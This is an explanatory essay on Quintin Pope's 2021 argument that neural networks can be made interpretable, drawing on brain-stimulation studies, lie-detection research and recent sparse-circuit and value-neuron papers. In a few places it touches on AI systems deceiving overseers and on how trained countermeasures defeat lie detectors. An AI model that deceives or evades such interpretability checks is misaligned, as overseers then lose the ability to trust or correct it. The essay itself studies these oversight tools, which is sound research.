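# Quintin Pope's "The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability"

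## What did Quintin Pope's 2021 post argue?

Quintin Pope posted the essay *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* on 16 December 2021 on LessWrong, a forum where many people write about the risks of artificial intelligence. He was then researching machine-learning interpretability, which tries to work out what goes on inside systems that learn from data. He argued that people can probably build systems that perform well and are much easier to understand than those of 2021. Most of his evidence came from brain research, some of it nearly seventy years old.

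### Neural networks and the wish to see inside

The systems in question are artificial neural networks, which consist of many *neurons*, units that each take in numbers and put out one number. Suppose a network sorts photographs, and one of its neurons responds to cars. For a certain photograph, it receives 0.9 from a neuron that responds to wheels and 0.5 from a neuron that responds to windows. It multiplies each of these by a *weight*, here 2 and 1, and adds the results to get its *activation* for this photograph, 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.3. (Real networks usually also add a constant and pass the sum through a simple function.) A photograph of an empty beach would give an activation near zero. Activations change with every picture, while the weights stay fixed after training.

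A training program adjusts a network's weights little by little until its answers improve. Because nobody chooses the weights by hand, engineers can print out every number in a network and still have no idea why it mistook a van for a car.

To find out, researchers typically train a *probe*, a small separate model that uses the activations to predict whether the photograph contains a car. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, though the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can try an *ablation*, in which they hold the car neuron at zero and see whether the network stops recognising cars. Both tasks are harder when a neuron is *polysemantic*, which means it responds to several unrelated things, such as cars and cats' faces. A high activation then doesn't show which of the two is in the picture, and switching the neuron off damages the network's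 ability to recognise both.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". The worry is largely about safety. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) argue that people need to understand a system's inner workings to make sure its values match theirs. Mechanistic interpretability is an especially ambitious kind of interpretability research in which researchers try to reverse-engineer a network into algorithms and concepts that a person can follow, in enough detail to trace causes. Pope had a similar motive, and took a special interest in lie detection from brain activity because it bears on deception by AI systems.

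### The alien AIs

Pope opened with a thought experiment. An alien hands over a collection of AI agents, some about as clever as a rat and some as clever as a person. They run on something like neural networks, but their designers followed inhuman principles and made no effort to keep them intelligible. A community of researchers has a few decades to study them, under these restrictions:

- Signals inside the AIs can run forwards, backwards or in loops, so there is no tidy order of layers.
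- Every AI is one of a kind. Each learned from its own data, and the data are gone.
- The AIs never stop running. Nobody can copy one, back it up, pause it, or run it again on a different input.
- Each AI lives in its own hardware, which has no digital connection to the outside. Researchers have to open it up and push in electrodes, and may break it.
- The electrodes are far bigger than the circuits, so they only ever pick up or influence a sort of local average.
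- Ten electrodes per AI is the limit.
- The technology is that of the 1960s, and nobody knows any of the machine learning or statistics that came later.

Pope wrote that, judging by the record of machine-learning interpretability, the researchers were very unlikely to find the places in the hardware that carry an AI's reward signal, or to find that those places were much the same from one AI to the next. He also considered it very unlikely that a current there would directly raise the reward that the AI perceives, or that the electrode's position would affect the kind and strength of the reward-seeking that followed.

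The alien AIs are brains, and researchers have done everything described. Pope credited James Olds and Peter Milner with discovering in 1953 that rats find a current in certain brain regions rewarding, and Robert Heath with similar results in humans in 1963. He also cited later work in which researchers reversibly disabled conditioned fear in mice, relieved some cases of stubborn depression by stimulating selected neurons, and reconstructed images (badly) from brain activity. He reported that even the more pessimistic studies of lie detection found accuracies of around 75%, but he said he was very unsure about these figures and asked readers who knew the field to point out any errors.

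Step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. By the 1960s, researchers could locate reward circuits in the brain and influence behaviour through them.
2. They had far worse access to brains than machine-learning researchers have to artificial networks.
3. They nevertheless got results that would have been surprising in machine learning in 2021. The likely reason is that brains are easier to interpret than the networks of that time.
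4. Natural selection never favoured brains for being easy for scientists to interpret.
5. So a process indifferent to interpretability came upon designs that perform well and are fairly easy to interpret. Such designs are probably not hard to find.
6. People who look for them on purpose should do better still.

**Conclusion:** people can probably build machine-learning systems that perform well and are much more interpretable than those of 2021.

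Premise 2 is the easiest to grant. In a May 2022 post on what interpretability could do for AI safety, Evan R. Murphy pointed out that researchers can see all of a network's weights, feed it any input and look at its training data. Early neuroscientists had no comparable access to the brain. The conclusion doesn't depend on applying neuroscience methods to AI. Pope clarified this in the comments on his post, where he put the third premise more bluntly: "the brain must be MUCH more interpretable than current artificial neural networks".

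That premise is an inference, and other things could account for the same facts. Pope listed four possible explanations. The first is that larger or more robust networks are easier to interpret in general. A network with too few neurons has to pack several concepts into a single neuron, and Pope took the polysemantic neurons that OpenAI had found in image networks as some evidence of this. The second is that brains are easier to interpret than artificial networks of equal size because of design features such as sparse connections. The third is that publication bias, cherry-picking and overselling make the brain results seem more impressive than they are. The fourth is that neuroscientists have put in more work and cared more about understanding their subject, while machine-learning researchers often give up before they start.

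The argument depends on how much each explanation contributes. If brains are easier to interpret because of their design, engineers have something to copy, which the conclusion requires. If the reason is size, they may only have to wait for networks to grow. But if neuroscientists merely tried harder, premise 3 fails, because brains would be better studied but no easier to interpret. There would still be reason to hope for progress on ordinary networks, but no reason to expect that better designs exist. Pope accepted that overstatement was probably part of the explanation, but he argued that if brains were as hard to interpret as networks, the results would be much weaker than they are, even after a discount. This is a judgement about how surprising the results are, and he had no common scale for comparing the two fields.

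The step from evolution also has a weak point, because natural selection can favour a trait without favouring it for its own sake. One commenter argued that brains need a lot of redundancy to survive blows and parasites, and that this redundancy is why a crude electrode works. On this view, a standard, highly optimised network is more like a program squeezed into the fewest possible lines. Pope replied that training often injects random noise into artificial networks, which should disrupt them more than the occasional knock disrupts a brain. He added that resistance to parasites, if anything, ought to make brains harder to take over from outside, and that if reliability does bring interpretability, that is one more reason for optimism. The last reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it changes the argument, because designers would then have to build in robustness to get interpretability,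 and premise 6 would no longer hold without that extra work.

### Two things under one word

Pope used "interpretable" as a catch-all term that covers both cases where "we can abstractly understand the algorithms a system implements" and cases where "we can modify internal states to usefully influence behavior in a predictable manner". In this sense, a system is more interpretable when such things are easier to do.

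Understanding and predictable control often go together, but either can exist without the other. In the reward experiments, a researcher who knows that a current in one spot will keep a rat pressing a lever has a good deal of control over the rat but may know almost nothing about the algorithm by which its brain computes reward. Conversely, someone might work out exactly how a network represents a concept and find that the representation is so entangled with others that any change to it has widespread side effects.

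Language models, the networks that produce text, show the same gap. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a 2023 reply to one of Pope's later essays, notes that anyone who has such a model can view every weight and activation and adjust the weights by training. It adds that it might still take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why the model wrote "apple" and not "banana".

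The oldest and best-known evidence in the post is about control, while the conclusion is about both control and understanding. Whether the evidence supports the whole conclusion depends on how closely the two are related. A commenter had distinguished finding clues about what a network is doing from understanding it completely, and expected complete understanding to reach a limit, since some of a leading physicist's concepts may be beyond most other people. Pope replied that these are points on a spectrum of completeness. Elsewhere in the thread, he compared interpretability to athletic ability, which has many components that tend to be correlated. If he was right, success with electrodes is at least a hint that brains are understandable. He offered no measurements of the correlation, and he agreed that worst-case reliability, probably the most important component, is a separate one.

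### The weaker claim about existing networks

Pope's thesis is about what people can build, but he also claimed, more modestly, that the networks of 2021 were less opaque than most people believed. He called the belief that deep learning is inherently uninterpretable "false (or at least exaggerated)" and said it was harmful because it gives researchers an excuse not to look. Either claim could fail without the other. Existing networks might be hopeless to interpret while some new design is easy, or researchers might learn to interpret existing networks so well that nobody needs a new design.

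For the modest claim he gave four examples:

- OpenAI's "circuits" researchers had worked out where image networks represent various concepts, and how the networks combine simple features into complex ones.
- DeepMind had located human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, and had found when in training each one appeared.
- *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* traced how parts of a language model detect patterns in a text and then favour the words that tend to follow them.
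- *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* identified neurons tied to single facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, and its authors could weaken, strengthen or alter those facts.

The last of these gave him the idea for a measure he called "suppressability", which is how far the probability of a correct answer falls when researchers switch off the neurons they think store the knowledge. He proposed training networks to score well on it, but warned that they might learn to do so without becoming any easier to understand.

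### Reception and later remarks

The post drew modest attention, with 66 points and 16 comments in the archive. According to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* (2023), 238 people voted in LessWrong's review of the posts of 2021, and the post ranked 121 on a list numbered from 0 to 148. That is in the bottom fifth, though about two thirds of the 452 nominated posts were left off the list because they never got the required review. The vote measures how much the community valued a post, not whether its argument holds.

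A reviewer who had spent several months comparing research directions in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) wrote that Pope's comparison with 1960s neuroscience had convinced them of interpretability's potential "more than I think anything else I encountered at that time". Murphy also put the post first among the reasons to think that interpretability would go well with enough money and talent.

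In the comments, Pope promised two sequels. One, probably to be titled "The case for optimism about radical interpretability", was to explore extreme methods, such as feeding an AI's activations into a human brain so that a person could acquire the AI's concepts directly. The other was to argue that systems which are easy to optimise also tend to be interpretable, for deep theoretical reasons, and that highly optimised networks will learn to make themselves more interpretable. Neither appears by title among Pope's posts on LessWrong up to February 2024 or on the Effective Altruism Forum up to September 2023. The closest in time is *Hypothesis* (Pope, 2022), from the following February, in which he proposed that training favours general circuits over narrow ones because a general circuit makes correct predictions on more of the examples and so gets more reinforcement. That is a theory of why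 networks cope with new data, and Pope did not use it to argue for the promised claim about interpretability.

Pope remained interested in brains. By 2023 he was working on shard theory, which concerns how people come to have their values. He told the podcast AXRP (2023) that anyone who wants to align AI with human values should have some idea of how those values arise.

Later that year he and Nora Belrose published "AI is easy to control", in which they called AIs "white boxes" and brains "black boxes". Unlike the 2021 argument, this one was about optimisation. A training program that has access to a network's weights can calculate which small change to each of them would bring the network's behaviour closer to what the trainer wants, even if nobody knows how the network functions, and no one can do that to a brain. Nate Soares, who posts as So8res (2023), took the argument to be about understanding.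 In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, he objected that there is a huge gap between having a network's weights and knowing what is going on in there. Pope answered that Soares had missed the point, which had "~nothing to do with mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability).

In the same reply, Pope dismissed attempts to draw conclusions about machine learning from biological evolution, because the two processes differ in the details that explain their results. His 2021 post had drawn on evolution, but mostly in a way that this objection doesn't affect. Premise 5 uses the brain as an example of what can exist, which doesn't depend on how the brain came about. Premise 6 is more vulnerable to his objection, because it compares what evolution found by accident with what engineers could find by trying, and the engineers have to search with the tools of machine learning.

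## Does brain research show that neural networks can be made interpretable?

Pope's argument from the brain holds only if the early electrode experiments found what he thought they found, and if they worked because of something about brains in general rather than something peculiar to reward.

### Rats that worked for a current

James Olds discovered the effect by accident. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he was giving a rat in an open field brief shocks to the brain when he noticed that it kept returning to where it had received the last one. Olds and Milner (1954) published the finding as *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*.

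Olds (1958) described the method in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*. Two insulated silver wires, each a quarter of a millimetre thick, ran through a hole in the rat's skull and stimulated the brain only at their tips, exciting cells at least half a millimetre away. When the rat stepped on a pedal, it received at most half a second of current and had to let go and press again for more. It got no other reward for pressing.

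The pedal stood by the only opening in the box, so every rat pressed it about 25 times in the first hour just by looking out, and then about five times an hour or less. With the electrode at a rewarding site, the rate rose to 200 an hour or more. At a punishing site, the rat pressed two or three times in the whole experiment. The rate depended heavily on the electrode's exact position. Rats pressed about 200 times an hour for a current at the front of the forebrain, often 5,000 times an hour at the back of the hypothalamus (a small region deep in the brain), and up to 7,000 times an hour in part of the midbrain. Olds sliced and stained each brain afterwards to check where the electrode's tip had been.

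A rat in a small box might press a pedal out of compulsion, so Olds also reported tests in a maze. Hungry rats learned to run it for the current almost as fast as other hungry rats did for food. The rats running for current took over 100 seconds on their first run of day one and 12 seconds on their first run of day four, before they had received any current that day. In another test, well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the pedal, and put up with far more painful shocks to their feet than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would bear for a meal.

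Olds learned something about reward even with this crude tool. A stronger current reaches cells further from the electrode's tip, so he raised the current in steps and measured how the rats' rate of pressing changed. In one strip of tissue, the rats reached their full rate at 10 microamperes and pressed no faster at 150. He inferred that the strip was thin and that the cells around it had nothing to do with reward. The experiments also counted against a leading theory of the time, that reward is only a reduction in stimulation, because the rats were working to get more stimulation.

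### Did the current feel good?

After others had tested the method on cats, dogs, goats, monkeys and dolphins, the psychiatrist Robert Heath and his group at Tulane University tried it on people. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* describes an experiment they published in 1963, in which a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures could activate them using a lever and a button. The researchers kept changing which electrode the lever and the button each controlled.

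Heath's 1963 paper, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, covers two patients. According to its abstract, patients will stimulate some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. José Delgado's book *Physical Control of the Mind* describes a similar case, a man with narcolepsy who had a stimulator for 17 weeks. He said one button made him feel "good", but it often left him impatient and anxious.

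The best-known patient is B-19, a young man in police custody for possessing marijuana. Heath was trying to "cure" his homosexuality. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes Heath's record that B-19 once stimulated himself 1,200 times in three hours, and that he protested whenever the unit was taken away. Heath wrote that B-19 reported pleasure, alertness and warmth.

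*Affective neuroscience of pleasure* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2008) reopened the question of what such electrodes do. It separates *liking*, the pleasure something gives, from *wanting*, the motivation to get it. When Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated the hypothalamus of rats in 1991, the rats ate at least four times as much as normal. If the stimulation had made food more pleasant, the rats should have shown more of the facial reactions they make to sweet tastes. They didn't, and if anything they gaped and shook their heads as though the sugar were bitter.

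On this reading, B-19 wanted to press the button and wanted sex, but Heath never quoted him as saying that the stimulation itself felt pleasant. Some later cases also support this reading. Schlaepfer and colleagues (2008) stimulated the nucleus accumbens, near Heath's sites, in people with depression. The patients usually couldn't tell whether the current was on. While it was on, one patient remarked that he had never seen Cologne Cathedral and meant to go, and he went the next day.

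One result that Pope thought would surprise people was that a current could directly raise the reward an agent perceives. Since the 1950s, researchers have been able to use a current to make a rat press a pedal thousands of times an hour, but they still disagree about what the current raises. Delgado described patients whose words and faces suggested real pleasure, and Berridge and Kringelbach accept that some electrodes may produce it.

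A commenter on Pope's post warned that the electrodes had found something in the brain that almost matches a natural human concept, and that ignoring the difference would be disastrous for anyone relying on such a reading to trust a superhuman AI. Pope replied that he wasn't proposing to borrow neuroscience's methods. The commenter accepted this and agreed that most of the reservations become reasons for optimism if the aim is only to make AI systems as interpretable as people. But they remained pessimistic about using interpretability to fix a bad system. They argued that if one person in ten shares your values, tools that work on humans can probably identify that person, but if none of the ten do, a neurosurgeon who could move single neurons would probably end up with ten people who are bad in stranger ways.

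Wanting and liking usually occur together, so a researcher who confused them could predict a rat's behaviour well for years. The difference would show up only in unusual cases, which matter most for safety.

### Lie detection

Pope wrote in *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* that he had expected lie detection from brain activity to be useless, and that any accuracy over 60% would have surprised him. He cited accuracies of 75% from the more pessimistic studies and 82% for a network that reads electrical activity from the scalp. He also mentioned laboratory claims of 90%, which he didn't really believe.

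Even if the 75% accuracy figure is correct, the test is less useful when lies are rare, because most of the statements it flags will be true. If 40 of 1,000 statements are lies, and the test is right about three quarters of the lies and three quarters of the truths, it will flag 30 lies and 240 true statements.

The bigger problem is that people can try to beat the test. Ganis and colleagues (2011) used brain scans to detect whether participants were concealing information. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33% after they trained the participants in countermeasures. One experiment can't show how every method would fare, but it tested the condition that matters most for catching a deceptive AI system. A commenter suggested that calibrating a lie detector might be as easy as having a person tell a few truths and a few lies in the scanner, but those lies would be told on request by someone with no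 reason to hide them.

So these figures add little to the argument. They are some evidence that brain activity carries information about lying when people cooperate, but they fall far short of showing that lies can be detected reliably.

### Reward may be the easy case

In Pope's thought experiment, each alien AI has learned separately from its own data. Brains differ from one another much less than these AIs do. Genes mostly determine where an animal's reward circuits develop, and Berridge and Kringelbach describe these circuits as largely shared between humans and other animals. A researcher who has found a rewarding site in one rat knows roughly where to look in another.

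The area of the brain where stimulation is rewarding is also large enough to find by chance. In an early experiment that Olds reported, researchers used 76 electrodes to try to sample points in the midbrain and forebrain at random. Rats worked for a current at 36 of the points, almost half, and avoided it at 11.

Most of what people want to know about an artificial network is different, because its concepts come from training and there may be thousands of them in no fixed place. The fair comparison in a brain would be something like a person's knowledge of chess, which no one could have found with a 1960s electrode. Pope's example of researchers switching off conditioned fear in mice supports his case better, because the mice had learned the fear. But the amygdala, which is crucial for learning to fear things, is in the same place in every mouse.

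Brains have one general advantage that engineers might copy, which is that neighbouring cells often do similar things. An electrode that averages over many cells is useful only if they do. Pope mentioned this regional specialisation and suggested that the energy required for widespread activity encourages it. In most layers of an ordinary language model, the order of the neurons is arbitrary. An engineer could shuffle them, rearrange the weights to match, and get the same outputs, so averaging over ten adjacent neurons would be no different from averaging over ten arbitrary ones.

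This difference in design is real and supports Pope's view that brains are easier to study in some respects. It is hard to judge how much easier from a tool's success, because a tool can work on one system and fail on another that people understand far better. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed this in their 2017 paper, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They used the methods of neuroscience to study a simulated 1970s chip, whose every transistor and connection is known, while it ran three video games. When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found some whose loss stopped only one game, such as *Donkey Kong*. These transistors did simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that only that game happened to need, but a neuroscientist might conclude that they were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

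Engineers designed that chip and can explain all of it, yet the ablations gave a misleading picture. If crude methods can fail on a system this well understood, their success on the brain's reward circuits is weak evidence that brains as a whole are easy to understand.

### How much better is the access?

Pope's second premise holds up well. Nine months before his post, Chris Olah, a leading figure in OpenAI's circuits research, made much the same comparison in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Olah said he didn't know much about neuroscience, but he was struck by how much easier it is to study an artificial network than a brain. The table compares the restrictions in Pope's thought experiment with what a researcher can do with a network whose weights are available.

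| Task | Brain, with 1960s tools | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Record activity | Ten electrodes at most, each averaging over many cells | Every activation, without noise, for millions of inputs |
| Repeat a test | No pausing, copying or re-running | Copy the network and run it again on any input |
| Trace the wiring | Signals run in loops through connections of unknown strength | Every connection and weight is on file |
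| Intervene | Push in an electrode and risk damage; the current spreads | Set one neuron to any value, edit its weights, then undo the change |
| Find what excites a neuron | Try things and see | Calculate how each change to the input affects the neuron |
| Build on others' work | Every brain is different, and none lasts | Everyone can study the same network |

The fifth row is the least obvious. Suppose a neuron responds to photographs of dogs. It might be detecting a whole head, an ear, or something that often appears alongside dogs. Researchers can start with an image of random noise and alter it until the neuron responds strongly, using *gradients*, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the response. If only an ear appears, the neuron probably detects ears. Olah noted that neuroscientists have tried something similar by using an artificial network as a stand-in for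 the brain, but features of the resulting image may matter only to the stand-in.

Researchers also benefit from studying the same network. Olah and his colleagues all knew that neuron 447 in one layer of InceptionV1, an image network, detects cars, and each neuron they understood helped them study the next. Because networks of this kind reuse the same weights across the whole image, Olah counts about 1,000 distinct neurons in the early stages of InceptionV1, compared with some 150 million in the human brain's primary visual area. A small team can therefore look at every distinct neuron in those stages.

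Olah concluded that researchers should exploit these advantages as ruthlessly as possible. To judge Pope's case, it would help to know what happens when someone uses them to search a network for what Olds found in rats.

### A reward system in a language model

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, did roughly that. They use "neuron" for one number in the *hidden state*, the list of numbers that each layer of a language model passes on to the next. They wanted to know whether a few of these numbers track how well the model is doing on a problem. Formally, they looked for the value of a partly written answer,

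V(sₜ) = E[r | sₜ],

where sₜ is the text so far and r is 1 if the finished answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. V is therefore the probability that the model will get the problem right from this point.

**The probe.** They trained a small two-layer network to estimate V from the hidden state at one layer. Since r is known only at the end, they trained each estimate to agree with the next one, and the last to agree with r. At an intermediate step the error is

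δₜ = γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁),

where V is now the probe's estimate and γ is a discount factor, which can make later rewards count for less. If γ is 1 and a clever step raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.7, the error is 0.3. Training reduces the sum of the squared errors.

For each number in the hidden state, Xu and colleagues added up the sizes of the weights that connect it to the probe's first layer. They then removed the inputs with the smallest totals and tested whether the probe could still predict success before the model had written a word. The probe did about as well with less than 1% of its inputs. They called the remaining inputs *value neurons*.

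The value neurons' predictions were modestly accurate. When a problem the model went on to solve was compared with one it went on to fail, the solved problem had the higher score 67% of the time across four models and two sets of problems. Guessing would give 50%, and the length of the question alone gave 62%. For the smallest model, question length predicted better than the value neurons on both sets.

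Switching the neurons off had a much larger effect. One model normally solved 75.2% of MATH500, a set of maths problems. The researchers set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in each of four layers, one layer at a time. Accuracy fell to 20.3% on average and to 1.2% in the worst case. It was 74.6% when they zeroed the same number of random neurons. Zeroing neurons picked in the same way for predicting the next word made no difference either. The model's scores on recalling facts hardly changed when the value neurons in one layer were zeroed.

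In their abstract, Xu and colleagues call this causal evidence that the neurons encode information about reward, but in the body of the paper they describe the results as preliminary. A probe trained on different answers might pick out different neurons, and some of those selected may just have unusually large activations. Zeroing those could ruin a long calculation for reasons unrelated to reward. The factual questions don't rule this out, because they usually need short answers, which leave less room for errors to build up. As in the *Donkey Kong* example, an ablation that destroys one ability and spares another doesn't show what the missing part did.

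The comparison with Olds's rats is also limited, because the rats worked to get the current, while Xu and colleagues damaged the value neurons but didn't test whether a model would do anything to activate them. "Reward" here therefore means a forecast of success, not something the model seeks. They came closer to practical use with a second group, *dopamine neurons*, which track whether the latest paragraph has made success more or less likely. When they used these neurons to choose the best of four candidate continuations at each step, average accuracy on MATH500 across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random.

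In one result that closely resembles the brain research, value neurons tended to be in the same places in two models that developers had made by further training the same earlier model. These models are more comparable to two rats than two networks trained from scratch would be, since rats share most of their genes.

The zeroing experiment also bears on the objection that brains are redundant while networks are compressed like the shortest possible program. The commenter who raised it thought that brains must have very poor suppressability, because losing a few cells shouldn't matter. Pope answered that researchers had suppressed fear in mice, and that amnesia and aphasia (the loss of language) are also forms of suppression. He also doubted that networks are so compressed, because training constantly changes every part of a network, so each part has to represent things in a form that the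 others can keep using. The results from Xu and colleagues support Pope on this point, at least for small amounts of damage. Losing a random 1% of a layer's hidden state should harm a fully compressed model, but it barely affected the one they tested.

If later work confirms that value neurons are what they seem, researchers will have found in a network what Pope thought so unlikely to be found there. Premise 3, that brains are much easier to interpret than networks, would then lose some of its support, but not all of it. Xu and colleagues needed every number in the hidden state and thousands of calculated adjustments to a probe, while Olds had only a pair of wires. Nobody has shown that a researcher limited to ten thick electrodes could find the value neurons.

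That handicap hardly matters for understanding AI systems, because no one has to work under it. If ordinary networks contain compact, findable parts that track something as important as expected success, the case for optimism is stronger, despite the weaker comparison with brains. But it then supports studying existing networks, and gives less reason to think that a much more interpretable design remains to be found.

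## Can networks be designed to be easier to interpret without losing performance?

In *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability*, Pope suggested that larger networks, training without dropout, and sparser connections between neurons would all improve interpretability. He expected the gains to be large, with little loss of performance. The most direct way to test this is to build such a network.

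### Larger networks

Pope's case for size was that larger networks have less need to pack several concepts into one neuron. Researchers call this packing *superposition*. A network in superposition represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping patterns of activation. Two neurons, for example, can hold three concepts:

- cars: (1, 0)
- cats: (−0.5, 0.87)
- trees: (−0.5, −0.87)

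A later neuron measures how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in that concept's pattern and adding the results. A picture of a cat gives a reading of about 1 for cats and about −0.5 for cars and trees, and the network can treat negative readings as zero. If the picture contains both a car and a cat, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for car and cat are each only about 0.5. This interference does little harm when the concepts rarely appear together, so superposition works well for storing rare concepts.

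Adding neurons may not make a network easier to interpret. If a network represents cars, cats and trees with two neurons, a third would let each concept have its own. But if the network would make fewer errors by also representing bicycles and teapots, training will favour adding those concepts over separating the existing ones. There are so many rare concepts that even a huge network may still benefit from superposition.

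In 2023, Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel tested how size affects the interpretability of nine image networks. They showed people pictures that activated a neuron strongly or weakly, and asked which of two new pictures would activate it strongly. People did no better with larger networks, or with networks trained on more pictures. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, an almost decade-old network that Olah's team had studied under its other name, InceptionV1.

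The evidence from language models is more mixed. Researchers trained probes on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and found that larger models used fewer neurons per concept on average. As the models grew, some concepts gained a neuron of their own, while others split into finer concepts or showed no clear trend. Increasing size alone therefore seems an unreliable way to make a model easier to interpret.

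### Dropout

*Dropout* is a training method that switches off a random selection of neurons at each step, often 10% of them, so that a network can't rely too heavily on any one neuron. Pope thought it was very bad for interpretability. If only one neuron represents trees, the network loses its concept of a tree 10% of the time. With two tree neurons, the chance of losing both is 0.1² = 1%, and with three it is 0.1³ = 0.1%. To keep the concept available 99.9% of the time, a network therefore needs at least three copies in each layer, so a researcher won't find one neuron that alone represents trees.

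Most developers of large language models no longer use dropout in their main training run, for reasons unrelated to interpretability. Dropout helps stop a network from memorising examples it sees repeatedly, and these models see most of their text only once. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that models trained without dropout performed better than models trained with it. They were also easier to edit by one method and no harder to edit by another.

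Pope was therefore probably right that developers could stop using dropout without losing performance, and there is some evidence that doing so makes models easier to control. But it has made them only modestly easier to understand, at best, because large models trained without dropout still have many polysemantic neurons.

### Sparse connections

Pope also thought that brains might be easier to interpret because each biological neuron connects to relatively few others. Suppose an artificial neuron's output should depend on whether a picture contains a tree. If the neuron connects to every neuron in the previous layer, that information can be spread across dozens of them. If it can have only a few connections, the network does better when the information is in one place. Pope proposed a training penalty that would push networks towards sparse connections.

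Four years later, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried something very close to this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each part of the model to zero. They kept fewer and fewer weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also zeroed about three quarters of the activations at each point in the model.

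To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model has to choose between two ways of continuing a program. In one, it has to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark, whichever opened it. They then looked for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected parts, that could do each task:

1. They attached a switch to every *node*, which is a neuron or one of the channels that carry numbers between parts of the model.
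2. They trained the switches to turn off as many nodes as possible while keeping the model's error on the task below a fixed level.
3. They froze each switched-off node at its average activation, so that it no longer carried any information about the input.

The sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of dense (ordinary) models that predicted code equally well. The circuits could still do the tasks when Gao and colleagues froze everything else, and disabling only the circuits made the models do much worse.

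The circuit for quotation marks has just 12 nodes and 9 connections. Near the start of the model, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another activates positively for double marks and negatively for single marks. In a later layer, an *attention head*, which copies information from one place in the text to another, uses the detector to find the opening mark. It then copies the other neuron's activation to the end of the text, which determines the closing mark.

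Another circuit allowed a harder test because it implied that the model would make a particular mistake. This circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, so two open brackets among 20 symbols look the same as one among 10. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would use too few brackets at the end of a long nested list, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Predicting a new error from a circuit shows some real understanding of it, although the team had picked these circuits for their apparent simplicity and spent about a day on each.

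### The price of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best models, and found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. By comparison, GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights.

The evidence here supports Pope's idea about size better than the evidence from ordinary networks did. At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero made circuits simpler but predictions worse. When Gao and colleagues made a model larger and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, both its predictions and its interpretability improved. Extra neurons seem to help if the design keeps them from all being connected to one another.

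Pope asked a researcher who co-wrote the Alignment Research Center's report on *eliciting latent knowledge* (getting an AI system to reveal what it knows) whether developers could train models to suit interpretability tools. Pope suggested that dropout was one obstacle. The researcher was open to changing how models are trained but feared that this could badly damage performance, since polysemantic neurons might work better. The researcher was more interested in disentangling such neurons, as others now try to do with sparse autoencoders, than in discouraging them. Pope answered by pointing to the brain.

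The results so far support the author's caution. Even the sparse models spread some concepts over several nodes, and Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be fundamentally useful. The brain is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because its hardware suits sparse connections. The chips that train AI systems are built to multiply full grids of numbers and gain little from zeros scattered among them, so a sparse design that is efficient in a brain can be very slow on a chip.

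OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes reducing the compute needed for interpretable models, either by finding more efficient ways to train them or by extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues began on the second approach by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate between their activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

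### Are the sparse circuits real?

Circuit size can mislead, because a search for the smallest circuit may find one that the model doesn't use. In 2026, a researcher repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the same pruning method also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she". The method had in effect built a new ability out of the model's parts by switching off selected nodes.

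In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. In the examples used for pruning, one person was always a man and the other a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. Many of the pruned circuits did rely on it and got these sentences wrong.

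The replication set switched-off nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Using zero gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The replication's criticism applies to the pruning, so sparse training could still be a good idea. The bracket prediction also still holds, because Gao and colleagues confirmed it on the whole model.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight to zero at a time, instead of pruning the model, and recorded where its predictions changed. They then had a language model describe those places with a short Python function, such as one that checks whether the current word is *import* or *from*, and tested the function on new text.

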